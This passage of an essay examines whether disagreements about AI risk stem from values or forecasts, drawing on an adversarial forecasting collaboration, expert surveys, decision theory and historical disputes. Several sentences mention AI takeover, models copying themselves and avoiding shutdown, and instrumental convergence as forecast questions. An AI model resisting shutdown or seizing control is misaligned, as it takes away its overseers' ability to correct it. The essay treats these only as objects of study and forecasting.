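If values were the hidden cause of these disagreements, they might become apparent when opponents question each other at length. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would bring them closer to agreement. The researchers ran the project in April and May 2023 and published a journal version of the paper, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025.

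Half of the 22 participants were skeptics: nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The other half, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They read, debated online, and held video calls in which each person had to summarize the other's view.

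The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The concerned forecasters' median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The skeptics' arguments had little to do with even the small fall in the concerned group's forecasts. Six members of the group lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the way governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. Another went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone. A takeover with many survivors didn't meet the definition of the outcome being forecast, so this person's forecast fell even though they hadn't become more hopeful about avoiding a takeover.

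Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap either, since both groups could summarize the other side's arguments well. Differences in what they expected to happen by 2030 explain little of it. The participants and researchers suggested about 250 questions that might bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers weighted each possible answer by its likelihood and estimated that learning the answer could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair, a skeptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%.

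The METR result also wouldn't bring the two participants into agreement. If METR found these abilities, the concerned participant's forecast would rise to 30.5% and the skeptic's only to 0.22%, leaving them further apart than before. If it didn't, the concerned participant's forecast would fall to 19.4% and the skeptic's would barely change.

The groups also trusted different people. Most concerned participants would be much less worried if several leading alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the risk, but the median skeptic wouldn't change their forecast at all. Skeptics tended to think humanity would die out only if many things went wrong, while concerned participants tended to think it would survive only if many things went right.

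Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the skeptics did. One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this might come from the position the group was defending, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will occur, while skeptics can point out that nothing like it has ever happened. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade good forecasters is a strong sign that the concerned group's argument is wrong too.

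The forecasts are now more than three years old. In the 2022 tournament from which the skeptics were recruited, superforecasters expected an AI to first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected 2030. AFP reported in July 2026 that systems from two Chinese companies had scored perfectly on that year's problems. Both groups might give different answers today.

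Koçak and her colleagues cite this project as independent evidence that disagreements about AI risk are not mainly moral. The evidence is weaker than it seems because the project's researchers asked for the probability of a defined event. Two people can give the same probability even if they disagree completely about how bad the event would be, so a difference in values had little chance to show up in the forecasts.

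### Why the gap nearly closed over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of more than half the human population, or a severe fall in well-being, in which people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10 (compared with about 5.7 in 2020–2022). The concerned group put the chance of at least one of these outcomes over the next thousand years at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%.

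These forecasts differ from the main ones in both the period and the list of outcomes. The researchers also asked about the wider list for the years before 2100, so we can change one thing at a time:

| What the forecast covers | Concerned | Skeptics | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 to 1 |
| Any outcome on the wider list by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 4.6 to 1 |
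| Any outcome on the wider list within a thousand years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 to 1 |

The wider list increases the gap in percentage points, so all of the narrowing on that measure comes from the longer period. The ratio shrinks mostly because of the wider list, which reduces it about 36-fold, and the longer period reduces it a further 3.5-fold.

The result could also depend on which change comes first. Testing the other order would require each group's forecast for extinction alone over a thousand years, which the researchers didn't ask for. If the skeptics had said 25%, the longer period alone would explain nearly all of the convergence, and the groups would mostly disagree about when AI will become dangerous. But if the skeptics had said 0.25%, the groups would still be very far apart on extinction, and the 40% and 30% would be close only because they include other disasters.

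The study can't separate the two explanations, because there is some evidence for each. Before 2100, extinction makes up less than 0.1 percentage points of the skeptics' 7.6%. If that proportion held in later centuries, their thousand-year forecast for extinction would be about 0.2%. But one skeptic said their view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because AI would have had time to become powerful and misaligned. The median skeptic expected AI to displace humans in 2450 as the main force shaping the future, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

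The agreement is also imprecise. The 40% and 30% figures are 100% minus each group's median forecast that none of the outcomes would happen. Adding the medians for the three periods the researchers asked about instead gives about 39% for the concerned group and 40% for the skeptics. Medians need not sum to 100%, and with only 11 people in each group, a 10-point difference may not mean much.

Groups with similar totals can also fear different outcomes. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction before 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.02%. But the skeptics gave a 4% chance, compared with the concerned group's 2%, that people would use AI to make life very bad without causing extinction, for example by creating a global surveillance state.

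Suppose a skeptic thinks such a surveillance state would be permanent and gives it Ana's value of −20 and extinction a value of −100. The surveillance state then contributes −80 to the skeptic's total (4 × −20), and all forms of extinction together contribute about −6 (0.06 × −100). That skeptic should worry much more about concentrated power than about extinction, and might oppose a central AI project for that reason. The researchers didn't ask how bad participants thought each outcome would be, so we don't know how many would see it this way.

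### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always turn off, while others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control.

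These are beliefs about how AI will behave, so the survey supports the view that much of the disagreement is about causes and forecasts. It also shows that people can agree on what deserves attention while disagreeing about the risk. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% agreed with both statements.

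Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21% of respondents had a good or fairly good knowledge of instrumental convergence, the premise that almost any goal gives an AI system reason to keep running and acquire resources. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety.

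Other evidence also suggests that unfamiliarity is not the main explanation. When Field gave respondents a short text to read, their opinions changed little, whichever text they got. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration read the arguments for concern, questioned experts, and spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, but still ended at 0.12%.

The sample limits what we can conclude about experts in general. About 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program.

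### From the danger to the policy

Ana and Ben disagree about the closed-weights law although they have the same P(doom) without it. Conversely, people who disagree about the danger may agree about a policy. Some of the skeptics considered even a 1% risk high. One thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

Values are likely to matter more in policy disputes because most policies reduce one harm but increase another. LeCun and Yampolskiy could argue about controlling superintelligence without saying how much freedom or economic growth they would give up for safety, but someone voting on a pause has to make that trade-off.

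Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio, two of the guests in *Why They Disagree*, agree that AI will eliminate jobs. Two of their four root disagreements are causal: whether the gains will be widely shared, and whether workers will recover without government help. The other two are about values: whether the change is desirable despite its effect on social stability, and whether it calls for urgent policy if people benefit on average. This is only one pair, and values made up just 6.7% of the root disagreements in the jobs debate as a whole, but most of that debate was about how AI would affect employment rather than what governments should do.

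In the adversarial collaboration, the researchers came closer to a policy question by asking about a six-month pause in AI development by 2030. The median concerned participant put the chance of existential catastrophe at 9% if the pause happened and about 22% if it didn't. The skeptics' medians were 0.09% and 0.10%. The differences, about −13 points and almost zero, are not necessarily forecasts of the pause's effect.

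Rosenberg and colleagues warn against reading the 13 points as the effect of a pause by itself, because most participants seem to have treated each event as a sign of what else had happened in the world. A pause might show, for instance, that governments could cooperate. The 13 points also don't measure the pause's effects on other outcomes, such as concentration of power or delayed cures.

The biorisk study by Williams, Righetti and colleagues is more useful here, because its participants forecast the risk of an epidemic with and without a set of safeguards that included closed weights. But it covered only one kind of harm and didn't ask how participants valued different outcomes. Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked people to compare catastrophes, but not to forecast a policy's effects.

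### A study of the policy question

Researchers could combine these methods in one study to find out why people disagree about a particular policy. They might recruit 60 supporters and 60 opponents of the closed-weights law that Ana and Ben considered. Each participant would first say whether the law would do more good than harm compared with current policy. Participants would then use standard gambles to value every outcome on a shared list. They would also forecast each outcome with and without the law, imagining that a lottery decided whether the law took effect. Half would give their values first and half their forecasts first, so the researchers could check whether either set of answers influenced the other.

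Pairing every supporter with every opponent would allow 3,600 swap tests, and the researchers could report how often each of the four diagnoses occurred.

The researchers would need to check that the calculations reflected people's real reasons. If 20 of the 60 opponents had positive totals, as Carla did, the researchers would have to ask them why they still opposed the law. They could also ask supporters whether they would still favor the law if a very reliable study confirmed an opponent's forecasts. A supporter whose total turned negative under those forecasts but who still favored the law would have some reason that the calculations left out.

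Finally, the researchers could repeat the questions a month later to see how stable the answers were. Suppose someone with Ana's forecasts valued permanent concentration of power at −20 the first time and −70 the second. Those answers fall on opposite sides of Ana's break-even value of −60, so the researchers couldn't say with any confidence whether that person's values favored the law.

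## Where values and forecasts cannot be cleanly separated

Ana and Ben know each other's values and forecasts because they asked. Most people who follow a dispute over AI policy know only which side somebody took. Speakers often leave their values unstated, and observers generally can't infer a speaker's reasons from the position alone, because many combinations of values and forecasts lead to the same position.

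### One choice, many possible reasons

A forum post, *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, imagines two billionaires, April and Autumn, who fund whatever they expect to save the most lives. At first both give to a malaria charity. They think that AI alignment research has a 0.001% chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. That comes to an expected 100,000 lives, fewer than the charity can save with the same money.

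Later both switch their donations to alignment research. April now thinks it has a 10% chance of working. Autumn still puts the chance at 0.001%, but moral arguments about future generations have convinced her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Each now expects to save a billion lives, so they make the same donations. Nobody could tell from those donations that April changed a forecast and Autumn changed a value.

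The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld analyzed the general problem in 1990. Suppose that probabilities P and utilities U fit all of someone's choices between bets. Take any other probabilities Q that don't rule out a state P allows, or allow one P rules out. Then multiply the utility of everything that could happen in each state s by P(s)/Q(s). The new numbers fit the choices just as well, because Q cancels out:

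Q(s) × [P(s)/Q(s)] × U(s) = P(s) × U(s)

For example, a 1% chance of losing 100 and a 10% chance of losing 10 each contribute −1 to the total. (The chance of avoiding the loss falls from 99% to 90%, so utilities in that state have to rise by a tenth to compensate.) Ana forecasts +0.5 points for permanent concentration and values it at −20, which contributes −10. She would reach the same verdict on the closed-weights law if she forecast +0.1 points and valued concentration at −100, or forecast +2 points and valued it at −5.

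Economists often try to learn people's beliefs from their bets, but bets also reflect people's values. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) imagines an expert who is sure that a certain candidate will win an election. She thinks this would be such a disaster for her country that she wouldn't care about any money she won from it. She therefore has no reason to bet on the candidate, and anyone who copied her bets would get the election wrong.

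The error can also be less extreme. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) describes a woman whose husband is paralyzed but may recover. Suppose she thinks he has a 50% chance of recovery, and an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to her if he recovered. She would be indifferent between receiving $1 if he recovers and $2 if he doesn't. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to her either way would conclude that she put his chance of recovery at two-thirds.

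The usual solution is to make that assumption anyway. Leonard Savage, whose theory relies on it, admitted in a letter that the problem was "serious" but said he was "willing to live with it" until something better came along. The assumption is especially doubtful for AI takeover. Someone who thinks takeover is likely may still refuse to bet on it, because they don't expect to be able to spend the winnings.

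### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask people what they believe. Economists have tended to prefer bets, partly because bets are meant to reveal the beliefs people are ready to act on. Direct answers also depend on honesty, and someone campaigning for a law may exaggerate its benefits. But Ana and Ben are trying to understand each other, so they have less reason to distrust each other's answers.

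Another remedy is to ask about hypothetical gambles in which a lottery with stated probabilities decides what happens. The person's own forecasts then don't affect the answer, so the answer reveals their values. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, 1983) showed that a person's beliefs and utilities can be worked out together if their actual preferences are consistent with the ones they would have under the hypothetical probabilities.

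This would tell the two donors apart. Suppose the malaria charity could save a million lives with their money, and a lottery determined whether alignment research worked. April would go back to the charity once the chance of success fell below one in 10,000, while Autumn would keep funding the research until the chance fell below one in 100 million.

The standard gambles that Ana and Ben used work the same way, since each states the chance of takeover. Once Ana's values are fixed, her other judgments reveal her forecasts. If she says the law's effect on concentration is as bad as a 0.1-point rise in the chance of takeover, and she considers concentration a fifth as bad as takeover, she must expect the law to raise the chance of concentration by 0.5 points.

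These answers are about imaginary choices, because nobody can run a lottery with a permanent dictatorship as one of the prizes. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond real choices. Tsakas disagrees and proposes a method that uses only ordinary bets.

In Tsakas's example, a husband enters a drug trial and has a 50% chance of getting the drug instead of a placebo. His wife cares whether he recovers but, given that outcome, doesn't care which treatment he got. Tsakas calls the treatment a proxy. Her bets about the treatment are reliable as long as each one applies only if he recovers or only if he doesn't, because money then has the same value to her whichever treatment he got.

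To see how this reveals her belief about recovery, suppose her bets show that she would put the chance that he got the drug at two-thirds if he recovered and at one-quarter if he didn't. These have to average out to the known 50%. If r is her probability that he recovers, then

r × 2/3 + (1 − r) × 1/4 = 1/2

so r is 60%. The same figures imply that she gives him a 40% chance of recovery on the placebo, which is what she believed before the trial came up.

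Tsakas compares this to a standard technique in statistics that replaces a doubtful assumption with one that is easier to defend. The wife clearly cares about her husband's health, but she plausibly doesn't care which pill he took once his health is known. The method could work for a misuse disaster, after which most people would still want money, but not for extinction, because nobody would be alive to be paid.

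So no one can tell from votes, donations or bets alone whether opponents differ in their values or their forecasts. Ana and Ben can still use the procedure because they ask each other directly, but they have to rely on each other's honesty and on answers about choices that neither will ever face.

### How much evidence is enough

Values can also enter a forecast legitimately. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments in their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers now call this the problem of inductive risk. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, gives the example of emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Criminal courts do the reverse,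 and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, gives a simple formula for the probability at which someone should accept a hypothesis:

threshold = badness of a false alarm / (badness of a false alarm + badness of a miss)

Suppose two safety testers both think there is a 30% chance that a new AI model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. One considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a false alarm, so she reports a model as dangerous whenever she puts the chance above 10%, and she reports this one. The other considers the two mistakes equally bad, which makes his threshold 50%, so he reports that the model is not dangerous. Anyone who read only their conclusions would think they disagreed about the model.

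The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do about it. If both testers wrote "30%", the reports would no longer show their disagreement, and a regulator could apply its own threshold. Ana and Ben's procedure follows Jeffrey's approach, because they state probabilities separately from how bad each outcome would be.

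Rudner anticipated this answer. To report a probability of 30%, a scientist has to accept that 30% is about right, and being wrong about that could also do serious harm. Douglas agrees that estimating the uncertainty only moves the value judgment into the estimate itself, where it is harder to see.

She also argues that values affect the data themselves. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, for two years, then examined slides of their livers for tumors, along with slides from an unexposed group. Over the next fourteen years, three other teams examined the same slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Whoever examines the slides has to decide how to classify the doubtful ones before officials see a cancer rate. Counting them as cancerous could lead to needlessly strict regulation, and counting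 them as healthy could lead to regulation that is too weak. An industry-sponsored re-evaluation in the 1990s helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

Tests of AI models require similar decisions. Suppose a laboratory reviews 200 conversations to see how often a model gave useful help with a weapon. The model clearly did in 40 of them, and another 60 are borderline. The rate is 20% if the reviewers leave out the borderline cases and 50% if they include them. A forecast based on only one of these figures would depend on whether the reviewers thought it worse to miss useful help or to count an answer that gave none.

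For practical purposes, the best reply is to report both figures and check whether the difference matters. Rudner is right that someone also has to decide which figures are worth reporting, and there may be no end to such decisions. But Ana and Ben's forecasts only need to be precise enough to show whether the law helps or harms. If Ana thought the law's effect on misuse could be anywhere from −0.5 to −1.5 points, her total would be between +15 and +25, and she would support the law throughout that range. Inductive risk therefore makes the procedure less exact but still usable. It could change a diagnosis when a total is close to zero, like the +3 Ana got when she adopted Ben's forecasts for misuse and takeover.

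MacCoun adds that different views about which mistake is worse can justify different verdicts, but not different readings of how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis. A forecaster who raises a probability "to be on the safe side" also counts the severity of the outcome twice. If Ana thinks the law would lower the chance of a misuse disaster by 1 point but writes down 2 because such a disaster would be terrible, she counts its severity again when she multiplies the 2 by the value she places on avoiding it.

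### Words that describe and condemn at once

Many words both describe and judge. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used "cruel" as an example in a 2002 book about fact and value. Calling a teacher cruel describes how the teacher behaves and also criticizes that behavior. Putnam argued that we can't always divide such a word into a neutral description and a separate attitude, because people who didn't share the attitude would have trouble seeing which new cases the word applied to.

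"Takeover" and "misuse" both describe an event and judge it. If a government used AI to shut down an enemy's power grid, people who condemned the war would call it misuse, while its supporters might call it defense. "Takeover" suggests that somebody has taken control wrongfully, so it is unclear whether the word covers a future in which people willingly hand control to AI systems and can never get it back.

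When people's values affect what they count as a "takeover," a difference in values can look like a difference in forecasts. Suppose two people both see a 5% chance that AI systems will seize control by force and a 3% chance that people will hand it over willingly and permanently. One sees nothing wrong with a willing handover, so counts only the seizure and puts the chance of "takeover" at 5%. The other thinks no generation has the right to give away its descendants' freedom, so counts both and says 8%. They agree on the chance of each outcome, but the swap test would record a 3-point difference in their forecasts.

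Replacing loaded words with plainer ones helps, but moral views may also affect how people apply the plainer words, even one that seems as factual as "dead". *Moral Evaluations of Organ Transplantation Influence Judgments of Death and Causation* describes an experiment with stories in which a surgeon removed organs from a comatose patient. Participants randomly assigned to read a version that made the surgeon's act seem morally bad were more inclined to conclude that the patient had still been alive before the operation.

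If Putnam is right, no list of outcomes can be perfectly neutral, but Ana and Ben only need descriptions that they both apply to the same futures. They could check this by each sorting a dozen borderline futures into the rows of their list and comparing the results. If they sorted them all the same way, any value judgment left in the wording would distort their forecasts very little. If they disagreed about the willing handover, they could give it its own row. The two people in the example would then each enter the same probabilities, 5% and 3%, and would disagree about how good or bad the outcome in the new row is.

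In harder cases, the disputants can return to Chalmers's test. If they can't agree whether voters "have a say" when AI advisers persuade nearly all of them to vote a certain way, they can ban that phrase and each say how bad such a future would be.

The procedure fails only when one person can't explain an outcome in terms the other can apply. For instance, someone might fear the loss of "human dignity" and insist that no other description captures it. Ben couldn't forecast or value that outcome, so the two couldn't exchange numbers for it. They could still use their other rows, but they couldn't trust the diagnosis if the missing outcome might outweigh the rest.

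### Factual beliefs that follow moral views

People's moral views can also change what they believe about the facts. *What Dilemma?* (Liu and Ditto, 2013) reports a survey about capital punishment, forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists, embryonic stem cell research and the promotion of condoms in sex education. According to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, the 1,567 participants rated how wrong each practice was even if it achieved its aims, then estimated its costs and benefits. The more strongly people thought that condom education was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease, the less effective they thought condoms were.

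The survey doesn't show which belief came first, so people may have condemned a practice because they thought it didn't work. *Decisions in moral dilemmas* makes a similar point about the thought experiment in which pushing a large man off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley and save several lives. Someone may refuse to push him on principle, or because they doubt that his body would stop the trolley.

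*Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, describes an experiment in which Liu and Ditto asked participants for their moral and factual beliefs about capital punishment before and after they read an essay. One essay argued that capital punishment was inherently moral and another that it was inherently immoral, and neither mentioned any harms or benefits. The essays changed people's moral views as intended. But people who came to see capital punishment as more immoral also came to think that it prevented less crime and that courts were more likely to execute the innocent.

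A larger experiment suggests that merely thinking about values can have such an effect. Barron, Becker and Huck (2025), in *Motivated political reasoning*, asked Americans to rate from 1 to 5 how likely factual claims on six controversial political topics were to be true. One claim was "Animals feel less pain than humans". Before answering, 385 participants rated moral statements on the same topics, such as "It is wrong to eat animals". Another 375 went straight to the factual claims.

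The average gap between people on the left and right was 0.27 points among those who went straight to the factual questions and 0.47 points among those who answered the moral questions first. The overall spread of answers barely changed, because the two sides moved in opposite directions. The increase of 0.2 points is small on a five-point scale, but the moral questions had given people no new information. The researchers had predicted the wider gap before the experiment, although they chose the exact statistical test later. They had also wrongly predicted that the overall spread would change.

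Ana and Ben stated their values before making their forecasts, which may have pushed the forecasts apart. Reversing the order would be safer. The effect might be weaker for them because they compared end states rather than judging whether the law itself was right or wrong, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Moral views can also influence how people judge new evidence. MacCoun's review describes a 1979 experiment in which 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment read two invented studies, one finding that it deterred murder and the other finding that it didn't. Both groups rated the study that supported their view more highly, even when the experimenters swapped the two studies' methods. MacCoun found strong support for this effect in later research, especially among people with extreme views. He found only weak support for the more famous claim that mixed evidence drives the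 two sides further apart.

People can't believe whatever they like, however. MacCoun cites research suggesting that they look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and that their personal views matter most when the evidence is ambiguous. Personal views are therefore especially likely to shape forecasts about takeover or permanent dictatorship, because there is so little direct evidence about either. Expertise may not reduce this influence much. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, a commentary on Liu and Ditto's paper, mentions other research in which people who understood science better were more divided along cultural lines.

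### When the swap test gives the wrong diagnosis

Motivated beliefs are the most serious of these obstacles, because the swap test assumes that a person's forecasts would stay the same if their values changed. When Ben took on Ana's values and kept his own forecasts, his total was −17 and he still opposed the law. Suppose, though, that he expects the law to raise the chance of concentration by 1.5 points only because he dreads dictatorship, and that he would expect 0.5 points if he held Ana's values. His total would then be 3 + 10 − 10 = +3, and he would support the law. Anyone relying on the swap test would have wrongly concluded that a change in his values alone couldn't change his mind.

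Ben checked for this bias by asking himself whether he would forecast the same increase under a regime he could easily live with. That check is weak, because people usually don't notice this kind of bias. MacCoun reports a better check from a 1985 follow-up to the capital punishment experiment. Telling people to be unbiased didn't help, but the bias disappeared when the experimenters asked them to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite. If Ben rejects a study that finds the law harmless to competition, he can ask whether he would have accepted its methods if it had found that the law let two companies control the market.

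The procedure fails if someone replaces each refuted forecast with another that supports the same verdict. Suppose a man says he opposes the law because it would concentrate power. When a study convinces him that it wouldn't, he says that the law would slow medical research, and when that proves wrong too, he says that nobody would obey it. His forecasts aren't the reason for his position, so we can't learn what would change it by exchanging them. He may object to the law on principle, in which case discussing the principle would be more useful.

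People can easily be wrong when they suspect opponents of letting their values shape their forecasts. MacCoun cites studies in which people on both sides of a dispute overestimated how far apart they were. He was also surprised to learn from surveys that most scientists funded by tobacco companies acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer.

One rough sign of motivated belief is that a person's forecasts all favor the same side. Liu and her colleagues were struck by how few people would say that an act they considered right might have bad results. Ben, by contrast, accepts that the law would make misuse and takeover less likely, and Ana accepts that it would make permanent concentration more likely. A person whose forecasts all favored one side could still be correct, since some policies have no serious drawbacks, but it would be fair to ask which finding would change their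 mind.

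## Arguing about the forecasts and the values separately

Once two sides know where they differ, they can take their forecasts to people with relevant evidence and argue about their values in other ways. In the 1970s two psychologists used this approach to help the city of Denver settle a dispute over police ammunition.

### The Denver bullet dispute

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets because they thought these too often left a wounded person able to shoot back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which flattens on impact. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused far worse injuries. A proposed law, the *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have barred them. Both sides brought in ballistics experts,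 and people argued for or against particular bullets.

The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who published their account in 1976, saw that the dispute over police bullets mixed up a question of value (what a bullet should achieve) with a question of fact (what each bullet does when it hits someone). Dhami and Mumpower (2018) write in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* that policymakers had become unqualified ballistics experts, and ballistics experts had become poor policymakers.

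Hammond and Adelman first asked the policymakers which effects of a bullet mattered to them. The three effects were the chance that a person hit in the torso could not return fire, the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each effect. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the effects, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights and combined them with the experts' ratings.

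The ratings showed that a bullet could stop people better without injuring them more. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that a bullet's stopping power depended mostly on the width of the entry wound, while serious injury and danger to bystanders depended on how deeply it penetrated. The bullet with the best combined score stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the one the chief had recommended. The City Council and the other parties accepted it, and the police began using it.

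Nobody had settled how much injury was worth accepting for more stopping power, but they didn't need to, because the new bullet was better than the old one on stopping power, serious injury and harm to bystanders. The weights mattered only for choosing among the best bullets. Dawes mentions eight for which no alternative was better on stopping power or harm without being worse on the other. Equal weights weren't neutral in that choice, because the ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders rose and fell almost together, so harm got about twice the weight of stopping power.

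Adelman later concluded that policymakers should make the value judgments in such disputes and technical experts should make the factual ones. For AI policy, legislators would choose and weight the outcomes, and forecasters would estimate each policy's effects. This would be harder than in Denver because experts can't test a permanent dictatorship the way they can test-fire a bullet, and their forecasts may differ as widely as Ana's and Ben's. But people arguing about AI can look for more options, as Hammond and Adelman did, before they argue about weights.

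### The science court

Some people proposed a "science court" in which scientists on opposite sides of a controversy would argue about the disputed facts before scientifically trained judges. The judges would report on the facts and leave the policy decision to others. In *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, the sociologist Allan Mazur, writing with Marino and Becker, argues for separating the two kinds of dispute.

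They think the separation only requires removing blatant value judgments, because values that all sides share, or that are too subtle to affect the decision, do no harm. For example, how many cancers a nuclear plant will cause each year is a factual question, but how many cancers people should accept in exchange for the electricity is a value judgment.

A bigger difficulty is that people state factual claims in ways nobody can refute. One opponent of supersonic aircraft wanted a science court to examine whether a fleet of them would reduce ozone by "up to 20 percent". Even a tiny reduction would have confirmed that claim.

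A science court would therefore have a referee to help the two sides restate their claims. Mazur tried this role in a dispute over high-voltage power lines in New York. Marino and Becker, who thought the lines might be dangerous, first claimed that the lines' electromagnetic fields can affect the human body, that they probably do, and that nobody can show that any likely effect is harmless. Mazur sent these claims to four experts on the other side, most of whom called them vague and untestable.

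Marino and Becker then claimed more specifically that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt power line would differ from unexposed people in growth, signs of stress, behavior, and nervous system and heart function. Researchers could refute this by comparing the two groups. Two experts found the claim specific enough to disagree with. A third still found it almost impossible to judge, and wanted a complete list of measurements so that nobody could propose new ones after a negative result.

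The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. The two sides had almost no direct contact during about three years of controversy, and Marino and Becker had thought one opponent considered any biological effect impossible. The opponent told Mazur that this wasn't so.

But the experts who defended the lines refused to debate. One feared that a debate would give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility, and another feared that an untried court might "go wrong". Mazur concluded that many technical controversies are mainly about political goals, though he thought a credible report could still help members of the public who hadn't taken a side. He considered the experiment largely successful, but it never reached a judgment on the facts, and he co-wrote the account of it with one of the two sides.

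People arguing about AI are also tempted to make forecasts too vague to test. Nobody can refute the claim that open models "could enable" a bioterrorist attack, but a trial could test whether, by the end of 2028, novices with an open model will complete Active Site's three laboratory tasks at least twice as often as novices with only the internet. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, in *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural*, recommend testing contested claims where possible. They also value "surprising validators", people who say openly when they agree with the other side. If a prominent supporter of open weights accepted a trial result that went against their position, other supporters might take it more seriously than they would a verdict from judges.

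### Choosing which forecast to argue about

Opponents who disagree about many forecasts should start with a crux, a question whose answer they expect to change their minds. To find one, they need three numbers for each question: their current forecast of the disputed outcome, the chance that the answer is yes, and their forecast of the outcome if it is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* reports such numbers from participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. One skeptic, under the alias Eve, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 3%. She saw a 15% chance that, before 2030, AI would play a part in at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks and a breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. If this happened, her forecast for extinction would still be 3%, so the question isn't a crux for her.

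Ana's main crux is how much the closed-weights law would raise the chance of permanent concentration, which she puts at +0.5 points. She might consider three questions about 2027:

| Question | Ana's chance of "yes" | Her forecast if yes | Her forecast if no | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will three companies earn over 90% of the revenue from frontier models? | 20% | +1.7 | +0.2 | 0.48 |
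| Will a government take over a frontier AI company? | 1% | +5.45 | +0.45 | 0.10 |
| Will AI companies spend more on lobbying than in 2026? | 95% | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

She gives "yes" to the first question a 20% chance. A "yes" would move her forecast by 1.2 points and a "no" by 0.3, so the average change is 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.48. A government takeover of a company would move her forecast more, but she thinks it so unlikely that the question is much less useful. She can also check her numbers, because the forecasts for "yes" and "no", weighted by their chances, must average to her present +0.5.

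The answer to the first question could also change her verdict. At +1.7 points, her total for the law would be 10 + 20 − 34 = −4, and she would oppose it.

An answer can change one person's forecast without bringing it closer to another person's. Suppose Ben's forecast is +1.5, and he thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely. He would move to +1.8 if the answer were yes and +1.2 if it were no. He and Ana would be only 0.1 points apart after a yes, but still a full point apart after a no.

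Questions that attract the most attention are often poor cruxes. *Conditional Trees* used interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions designed to change people's minds about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, which showed how much they expected each answer to change their estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100. Among questions that would resolve in 2030, the average new one was nine times as informative by this measure as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. However, the forecasters may change their minds less than they expect.

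### Rules with agreed triggers

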